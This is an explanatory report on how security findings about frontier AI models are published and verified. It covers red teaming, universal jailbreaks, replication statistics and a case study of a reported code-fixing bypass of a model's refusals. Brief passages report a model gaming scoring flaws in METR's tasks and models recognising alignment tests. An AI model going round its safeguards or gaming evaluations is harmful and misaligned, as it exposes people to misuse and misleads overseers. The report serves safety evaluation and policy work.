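# Publishing and Verifying Security Tests of Frontier AI Models

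## Security findings about AI models, and what it means to verify one

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to general-purpose AI models that can write software, answer hard questions in biology and chemistry, and find weaknesses in computer systems. Some of these abilities would help criminals as readily as scientists, so the companies add protections, and people inside and outside the companies test them. A security finding is the result of such a test, either that the tester got past the protections or that they tried and failed. Governments, customers and competitors act on these findings and need a way to tell whether they are true. But the best evidence for a successful bypass is usually a set of instructions for repeating it. This raises the questions of whether AI developers should publish independent replications of findings about their models, and how anyone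 can verify a test whose details stay secret.

Both questions mostly concern "frontier" models, the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available.

### Safeguards and red teaming

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model. Some safeguards are part of the model, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers and account monitoring. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Account monitoring checks longer stretches of use for signs that a customer is malicious. Developers combine safeguards because each one lets some misuse through. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues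 (2026) rate content filters as very effective at reducing misuse but still vulnerable to some attacks.

What a finding means depends partly on which requests the developer chooses to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company had released that June, describes a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. A tester can therefore report a genuine bypass that unlocked only routine material.

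Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Testers attack a language model mostly through writing, by rephrasing, disguising or dividing up a forbidden request until the model answers it. A way of prompting that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of behaviours, than about narrow ones, which unlock a single behaviour.

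Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's protocol for outside red-teamers, who are given eight forbidden questions and asked to find one strategy that works on all eight. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as an answer from a model with no safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 requests within a single field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The same technique could pass one test and fail the other, so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak is hard to check unless the tester gives the threshold.

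### Reproduction, replication and audit

People use "verify" for three different activities. To see how they differ, suppose a tester named Ines finds a phrasing that gets a company's model to help forge identity documents. She sends 20 requests with that phrasing and judges that 16 of the answers would really help a forger.

Reproduction means repeating a test with the original materials and method. A colleague takes Ines's 20 prompts, the same version of the model, the same settings and her scoring sheet, and gets 15 useful answers. That is good evidence that Ines reported her test honestly and that her result was not just luck. But if her scoring sheet is too generous, the colleague's scores will be too generous as well.

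Replication tests the same claim with different people using their own materials or method. A second laboratory, knowing only the general idea of the technique, writes its own scoring sheet and 40 requests, and gets 14 useful answers, or 35% compared with Ines's 80%. The technique clearly has some effect, but a smaller one than Ines thought, perhaps because her 20 requests were easy. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which distinguishes the two terms in much the same way, warns that the outcome may not be a pass or a fail and that a degree of agreement often describes it better.

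An audit is a third party's check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Suppose the company announces that it fixed the flaw within two days, as its own policy requires, and that no customer had exploited it. Outsiders couldn't verify either statement by sending prompts to the model. An auditor with access to the account logs and the classifier's change history could check both, and might find that the fix went live on day four and that one product kept no logs. Brundage and colleagues argue that such access matters because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

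The technical literature sometimes swaps the meanings of the first two words. In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, adopted badges for its papers. As the National Academies note, "replicability" on these badges meant reusing the original author's materials, and "reproducibility" meant building new ones.

### The claims that need checking

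A dispute over a security finding can turn on any of five claims:

- The bypass happened.
- It gives an attacker something new.
- It still works.
- The developer's fix works.
- A search that found nothing was thorough.

Even the simplest of these, that the bypass happened, depends on someone's judgement of an answer, because a model can reply at length without providing anything usable. Testers who make thousands of attempts use another AI model to judge the answers, and these automated graders make errors. Timm and colleagues compared their grader with human labels on 600 attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so their published counts are more likely too low than too high. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that its graders tended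 to make the opposite error, marking safe answers as unsafe.

To know whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything new, testers need to compare its answers with those from weaker models or a web search. If the answers are the same, the jailbreak adds little. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on this "capability gain", which many tests leave out. The FAR.AI graders checked that answers were specific and on target, but nobody checked whether the technical content was correct. The results show how often safeguards failed and don't measure how much a real attacker would gain.

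Findings also go out of date, because developers keep changing their models and classifiers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common flaw-reporting system, says that a single product name such as Claude covers several versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. Developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw requires knowing the version, the mode and how the tester reached the model. Anyone checking the finding needs these details too. If a jailbreak fails on the website a week later, the original report may have been wrong, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the website may have a classifier that was absent where the original tester used the model.

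A fix can seem more effective than it is, because a developer can block the exact prompts in a report without addressing the weakness behind them. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their techniques from public sources and reworded them because they expected providers to have patched the widely circulated versions. The underlying mechanisms still worked on some models. A fair test of a fix therefore needs new wordings. It should also count the harmless requests that the fix now blocks, since otherwise a classifier that refused everything would get a perfect score.

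The hardest claim to check is that a search found nothing because there was little to find. In July 2026 the FAR.AI team tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer on the leading models of four companies. None was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share *p* of all possible combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 random draws all failing would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. A success rate above 0.3% is therefore unlikely, assuming the draws were roughly uniform and ignoring grader error. But the team counted more than 100 million possible combinations, so even a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

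The skill of the searcher matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal (under 2%), compared with 231 of the expert's 500 (46%). The expert's failure against the other two models is therefore much stronger evidence of their robustness than the random search results. But it covers only fixed attacks. The team left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which it considers particularly effective against the best-defended models, and it says that its result "does not guarantee security".

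### Why the evidence is also a weapon

All of these checks would work better with the tester's complete record: the exact prompts, answers, settings and scores, along with everything the tester tried if a search failed. In ordinary science, publishing full methods gives critics what they need and usually harms nobody, but the complete record of a successful jailbreak is a working attack that any reader can use and the tester can't take back.

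Maple and colleagues withheld their prompts, templates, code and detailed configurations, and reserved the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They did this partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers can train their models on published test prompts, which raises scores without making the models any safer. As a result, little outside checking has taken place. By the time of publication, the only review they could report was one member organisation's look at the attack implementations. FAR.AI published a redacted report and offers the full one, on request, only to governments, AI developers and established security researchers, so other readers have to take the numbers on trust.

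Leaving out the prompts doesn't fully solve the problem either. An attacker can still use a table of which models are weak against which broad types of attack to decide where to start. How much that helps depends on the attacker, and testers have to estimate it before they publish.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

The computer security field has decades of experience handling details that are dangerous to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, for example, a researcher first tells a product's maker about a flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The field developed such practices for software bugs, and flaws in AI models differ from software bugs in ways that make these practices harder to apply.

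Many ordinary software bugs appear whenever someone repeats the right steps on the right version, but a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it fully on the next. Testers therefore measure success as a rate. If a technique works 30% of the time, a checker who tries it five times has about a one-in-six chance (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17) of seeing it fail every time, and may wrongly conclude that the finding was false.

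A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, because the models are trained on similar data with similar methods. Longpre and colleagues describe flaws that affect many systems and note that companies do not, by default, pass the reports they receive on to other companies. The person who found the flaw has to notify each company separately. If that person tells only one company and publishes after it fixes the flaw, the other companies' customers are exposed. Conventional software also has shared flaws when many products contain the same component, but the component's maker can usually write one fix for all of them.

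The deepest difference is that often no patch removes the flaw completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw with a technique that makes the database treat whatever the visitor types as data, never as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads, may therefore never have a complete fix. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, but jailbreaks also exploit the model's sensitivity to wording, and there are endless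 ways to reword a request.

Official bodies and developers broadly agree that AI models probably can't be made fully secure. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) cites findings by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others that nobody can fully secure an AI system. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

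Developers can make their models harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government testing, up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse. For another model that came out six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and a new technique. So "fixed" generally means "harder to break", and someone has to measure how much harder. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even more difficult to secure because the developer can't repair the copies that other people hold.

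### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models before and after release, and they have the best access and the strongest interest in a good result. Contractors and paid red-teamers attack a model at the developer's invitation and on its terms. Independent researchers, at universities and at groups such as FAR.AI, choose their own targets, usually with the same access that customers buy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the American government, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies' pre-release tests with finding problems that developers then fixed. Rival companies also test one another's models. A report by researchers at Amazon, which builds its own AI models, preceded the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5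 in June 2026.

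## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over an unpublished finding

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, because the US government had restricted them after learning of a still-unpublished test report by Amazon researchers.

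Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Narrower jailbreaks were found immediately. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on launch day in tests by 0DIN, a firm that offers a scanner for such testing. The same testing had found 91 that worked on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The argument that followed was therefore mostly about what an attacker would gain by bypassing the safeguards, and much less about whether anyone could.

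### From Amazon to the White House

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within days of its release. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that the researchers found a way past the safeguards and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source, quoted by Politico, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a WIRED reporter who said Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems.

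Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The Financial Times, which Mowshowitz also quotes, reported that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised only the broader concern.

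Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night "to share a report", and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. It is still unclear what those other companies had found. Administration officials told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that testers had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic believed the government had received one narrow potential jailbreak.

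### The directive of 12 June

Accounts of that Friday also conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. In the calls, Anthropic officials did play down the finding, arguing that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things.

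At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. That seems to have been the intention. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Amodei told Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that called Fable 5 repeatedly, and it logged the end of his access at 9:59 p.m.

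### Who had read the report

Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics. This is a fair complaint about procedure, but the company had already reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive, and had checked that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capabilities described there. It lacked confirmation that the officials were relying on that report alone.

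What the officials had read is harder to establish. Amazon's offer to share the report suggests they could have had it by Thursday night. The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), calls it "the White House's report". Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that reviewers at the National Security Agency, as well as Amazon's executives, had raised concerns about jailbreaks. But none of these accounts names an official who had read the report before the directive went out, or describes a government test of the technique before that date. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind its decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic says it reviewed the report and evidence with the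 government over the following two weeks, so officials had presumably read it by the end of the month.

The report had not been published. Amazon at first would not even confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). In June, almost everything outsiders knew about the report's contents came from one person.

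### Moussouris's review and the open letter

Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and co-wrote the international standards for that work. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion, apparently before the directive, since she writes that nobody expected it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security issues. Some of it was open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts that test whether the patches work.

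A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that an attacker could therefore use a request to fix code to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was a bypass. She argued that finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day, and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at defensive work. She also told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

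She gave an expert reading of someone else's results and doesn't describe running the tests, so her assessment was closer to peer review than to a reproduction. She also describes test scripts that someone could turn into attack code with further work, whereas Anthropic wrote on 30 June that in one case the model itself produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The difference may only be in the wording, because a script that tests a patch often works by trying the attack, but nobody can tell without the report.

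SC Media reports that on Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed by the next day, including staff at Nvidia, Google and Adobe. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they already used other models, some of them open-source, for such work. The signatories knew these tools well, so their letter is decent evidence of what rival models could do in June 2026. It provides almost no evidence about Amazon's test because, as Moussouris acknowledged, they hadn't read the paper.

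### The controls come off

Talks in Washington stalled in the week after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, after his department decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Baran, Lutnick's letter justified this by citing an updated evaluation of the risk and Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation, and he reserved the right to bring the controls back. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

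Anthropic published its fullest account of the evidence on 30 June. It reported that when it ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models, many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named could produce the single exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If that is right, the demonstration gave an attacker practically nothing new.

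However, Anthropic carried out the comparison itself and did not report the prompts, numbers of attempts or success rates. The tasks were also easy, and a task that the weakest model can complete can't show whether the strongest model would have gone further.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It didn't say how many attempts this figure is based on or how much they varied the original wording. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just said could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore makes sense mainly as a precaution, in case the technique could have gotten more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did.

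According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published nothing about these tests, so their methods and results are known only through Anthropic, whose product was being tested. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as a national security problem.

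Amazon also endorsed the new version. Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its red team had worked with Anthropic on the protections and believed the result further reduced the risk of misuse. She gave no figures and didn't discuss the original report.

### Reasons for haste, and the interests involved

The administration justified acting within a day partly by citing the source of the warning, which Sacks described as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, so could foreign adversaries. An official told Axios that other companies' models fell below the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model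 at or above it would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its defences first.

Distrust of Anthropic mattered too. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the directive to more urgent fears about China, and Fortune summarised Semafor as saying the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Mowshowitz, citing The Verge, says this was a confusion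 with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

Nearly everyone who described the finding had something at stake. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and, as AWS announced at the launch, sold Fable 5 through its cloud, so the shutdown hurt it. But it also builds competing models and has government customers to satisfy. These interests conflict, and there is no good evidence that any of them explains Jassy's call. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong incentive to call the finding minor. The administration had fought with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner openly questioned whether the directive came from "objective national security concerns or something else".

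Anthropic's choice of reviewer didn't help it in Washington. Moussouris told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, and she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so she had firm views as well as rare expertise. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an official called her a "radical Democrat" and suggested that her involvement had made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly, but they made it harder for her reading to settle the dispute, because Anthropic had picked her and the other side distrusted her.

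### What a published replication would have settled

The easiest point to settle was whether other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's test, which could be checked without using Fable 5. Anyone with the researchers' code samples could have run them through Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 over the weekend of 13 June and published the scores. Releasing the samples would probably have given attackers little, since they contained known and invented vulnerabilities, and Moussouris had publicly described the central request by Monday. Officials would have found an independent result that matched Anthropic's much harder to dismiss than the company's word on the telephone.

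Outsiders couldn't test the bypass itself during the shutdown, because they no longer had access to the model. Hall says the shutdown cut 0DIN's work short. Mowshowitz notes that the controls also shut out UK AISI, one of the few bodies with the skill and standing to check the claim. He quotes reports that the British prime minister asked for an exemption and didn't get one. Once Fable 5 was back, outsiders could at least try new wordings against the improved classifier.

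The most important factual dispute was whether the technique gave access to abilities that only Mythos had. Repeating Amazon's test couldn't have settled this, because weaker models passed it too. Mowshowitz rejects one argument for the government's side, that a bypass is alarming even if the first people to use it do nothing dangerous, because the next ones may. To settle the dispute, he proposes a test on real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique gave attackers no meaningful advantage, at least on that kind of task. Unlike Amazon's samples, the materials for this test would be dangerous to publish until the software was patched.

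A replication would not have revealed whether there had been Chinese use of the jailbreak, which only account logs could show, or who said what to whom on 12 June. It also could not have settled how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic held that a narrow jailbreak should never be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that such a standard would stop every company from releasing new models. Officials thought that a developer with a model this capable should fix or withdraw it first and argue afterwards. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the jailbreak claim was nonsense, believed that Anthropic should have taken the model down while it made its case.

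The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote on 26 June that the severity of the flaw was still contested. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on other companies' models before choosing a response. Officials could do this without publishing anything. An initial check might also be quick, since Anthropic had compared the reported capabilities with at least one rival's model by the evening of the directive.

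## How a finding is replicated, and why replications fail

A quick check can show that a reported jailbreak works at least once, but governments and developers usually also need to know how often it works, on which version of the model, and how much the answers would help an attacker. Measuring this takes a planned test, and a badly planned one can easily appear to refute a true finding or confirm a false one. In a prominent recent example, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests and got four leading chatbots to produce attack plans. Anthropic replied that it couldn't verify the result.

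### Deciding what to repeat

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, which are companies that build frontier models, use outside assessors. One use is "confirmatory assessment", which checks tests the developer has already run and can take three forms. In replication testing, the assessors run the tests again. This can expose a bug in the code that someone reading only the test's design would miss, but it may not reveal that the test asks the wrong questions. In a methodology review, the assessors ask whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they follow the developer's argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

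The forum's "replication testing" can mean running identical prompts with identical scoring, which is reproduction in the sense used here. Replication is closer to what the forum calls a "robustness assessment", in which outsiders choose their own methods. A developer could therefore truthfully say that outsiders had "replicated" its results when they had only rerun its own test.

Assessors rarely repeat everything. According to the forum, they more often pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves money, but they may never recheck a reassuring result that is wrong by a wide margin.

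The checker must also decide what kind of claim they are testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims that a model can do something, that a safeguard resists attack, and that one model outperforms another. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use whatever set-up brings out its best performance. To test a safeguard, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic adversary could manage. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it asks evaluators to use its own coding tool, Codex, as a minimum set-up for testing its models' capabilities. But its advice on safeguards is more credible because following it would make the tests harder to pass.

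### Fixing the model and the method

The checker starts by recording exactly what they are testing. OpenAI's list of what to record includes the model, its reasoning setting, the tools it can use, the safeguards and the "harness", which is the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and retries failed steps. The date and the type of account also matter. Customers using a programming interface can often choose a dated version of the model and set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. On a website, the model's developer usually makes both choices.

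A checker who specifies the exact model version still controls only part of the system, because the developer can change a classifier without renaming the model. A technique might work in 8 of 20 attempts on Monday and in none of 20 on Friday. If the success rate were still 40%, the chance of 20 straight failures would be 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000, so something has almost certainly changed. The checker can't tell from these results what changed. The developer may have updated the model, retrained a classifier or flagged the checker's account.

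To narrow this down, the checker can repeat the attempts from a second authorised account, through another product that uses the same model, and on the older version if the developer still offers it. The checker can also send the same set of harmless but borderline requests every day. If the model suddenly starts refusing those as well, a classifier has probably become stricter.

Next the checker obtains the original prompts or rebuilds the technique from a description. Ideally, the checker starts with the original materials on the original model version and then changes one thing at a time. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the checker rebuilt the technique badly. The checker should also send each request without the technique, because if the model answers anyway, there was no refusal for the technique to bypass.

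The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to get a near-identical model version and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring sheets. It says that those who do get them often find mistakes in how the original team ran its test, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in wording, biased scoring, or effects of settings such as temperature. The forum gives no figures for how common these problems are, so its account is best read as practitioners' experience.

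### How many attempts are enough

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a checker can do everything correctly and still miss a real flaw. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a checker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing them all fail. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the checker needs 59 attempts, the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05. Attacks that succeed less often require more attempts.

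| True success rate | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures in a row. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures, the success rate is probably below 1%. After 100 failures, it could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

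Low success rates matter because attempts can be cheap. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs ten cents and works 1% of the time, a success costs ten dollars on average, which would deter almost no attackers.

At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true chance can be much lower or higher. A technique might average 1% across 100 different requests because it always works on one of them and never on the other 99. Someone who picked one of those requests at random and sent it 100 times would then have only a 1% chance of succeeding. If the developer suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with one account gets ten attempts, which give about a 10% chance of success even if they are independent.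 But an attacker who studies each refusal and rewords the next request may do better than 63%.

A checker can reduce the problem by spreading attempts over many requests, wordings and days. They should also report how many different requests succeeded, because 100 copies of one prompt contain much less information than 100 different prompts.

### Grading the answers

In practice, a "success" is an answer that a grader marked as harmful, whether or not it really was. When real successes are rare, most of those marks can be wrong. The automated grader in FAR.AI's July tests wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it graded 100 answers from a model that never gave a harmful one, it would have about a 90% chance of marking at least one as a success. If the true success rate were 1%, it would mark about three answers in every 100 as successes,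 and three-quarters of those marks would be wrong. At a true rate of 50%, it would undercount and report about 39%. People with the right expertise should therefore read every answer marked as a success when successes are rare, and a good sample of those marked as failures when successes are common.

A correctly graded pass isn't necessarily dangerous either, because the answer may be technically wrong or no better than what a library offers. So the graders also need comparison answers, like those Anthropic collected from other models for the tasks in Amazon's report.

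Graders should also work blind. Knowing that an answer came from a supposedly dangerous jailbreak, or from a rival's model, may affect how they score it. A colleague can remove the names and shuffle the jailbroken answers with answers to plain requests, answers from weaker models, material from public sources and a few items that experts have already scored. Two graders then score everything separately. If they often disagree, the headline number depends heavily on who did the scoring.

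Careful review can substantially change a model's score on a capability test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task would take a person. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. When they counted only the remaining successes, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

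### Skill, effort and the test set-up

Two honest teams can also get different results because one is better at attacking models. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI says the testers used Codex to write a custom harness that applied the bypass automatically throughout each session. Someone who knew the same bypass but typed it in by hand might have seen it stop working after a few steps and reported a weaker jailbreak.

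OpenAI concludes that a developer can't claim robustness to expert misuse based on tests that used simple prompts. It also warns that testers with far more resources than any plausible attacker can make a flaw look worse than it is. Both are reasons to state the testing budget. In another UK AISI test, of models' hacking abilities, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

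FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert jailbreaks showed that skill can matter as much as budget. An inexperienced team's failure to replicate a jailbreak therefore shows little about what an expert could do, but a success shows that the jailbreak works and takes little skill to use.

The model may also respond to being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition. Apollo found little evidence that recognising the test changed the answers. If a model behaved more cautiously when it suspected a test, a checker could see refusals that an ordinary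 attacker would not, which is one argument for covert testing.

### Reporting the result

The checker should decide on the number of attempts before starting. Testers who stop at their first success and then divide one by the number of attempts overestimate the success rate. At a true rate of 5%, their estimates would average about 16%. Writing the plan down beforehand prevents this, and a cryptographic commitment can later prove that the plan existed before the test.

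A result should also be reported with a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time, and it is wide when the sample is small. Ines, the tester whose phrasing got a model to help forge documents, succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, which gives an interval from about 56% to 94%. The second laboratory succeeded in 14 of 40, which gives an interval from about 21% to 52%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, and the next step is to find out whether the requests, the scoring or the testers differed. If the laboratory had made only five attempts and succeeded twice, its interval would have run from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to show whether the two results disagreed.

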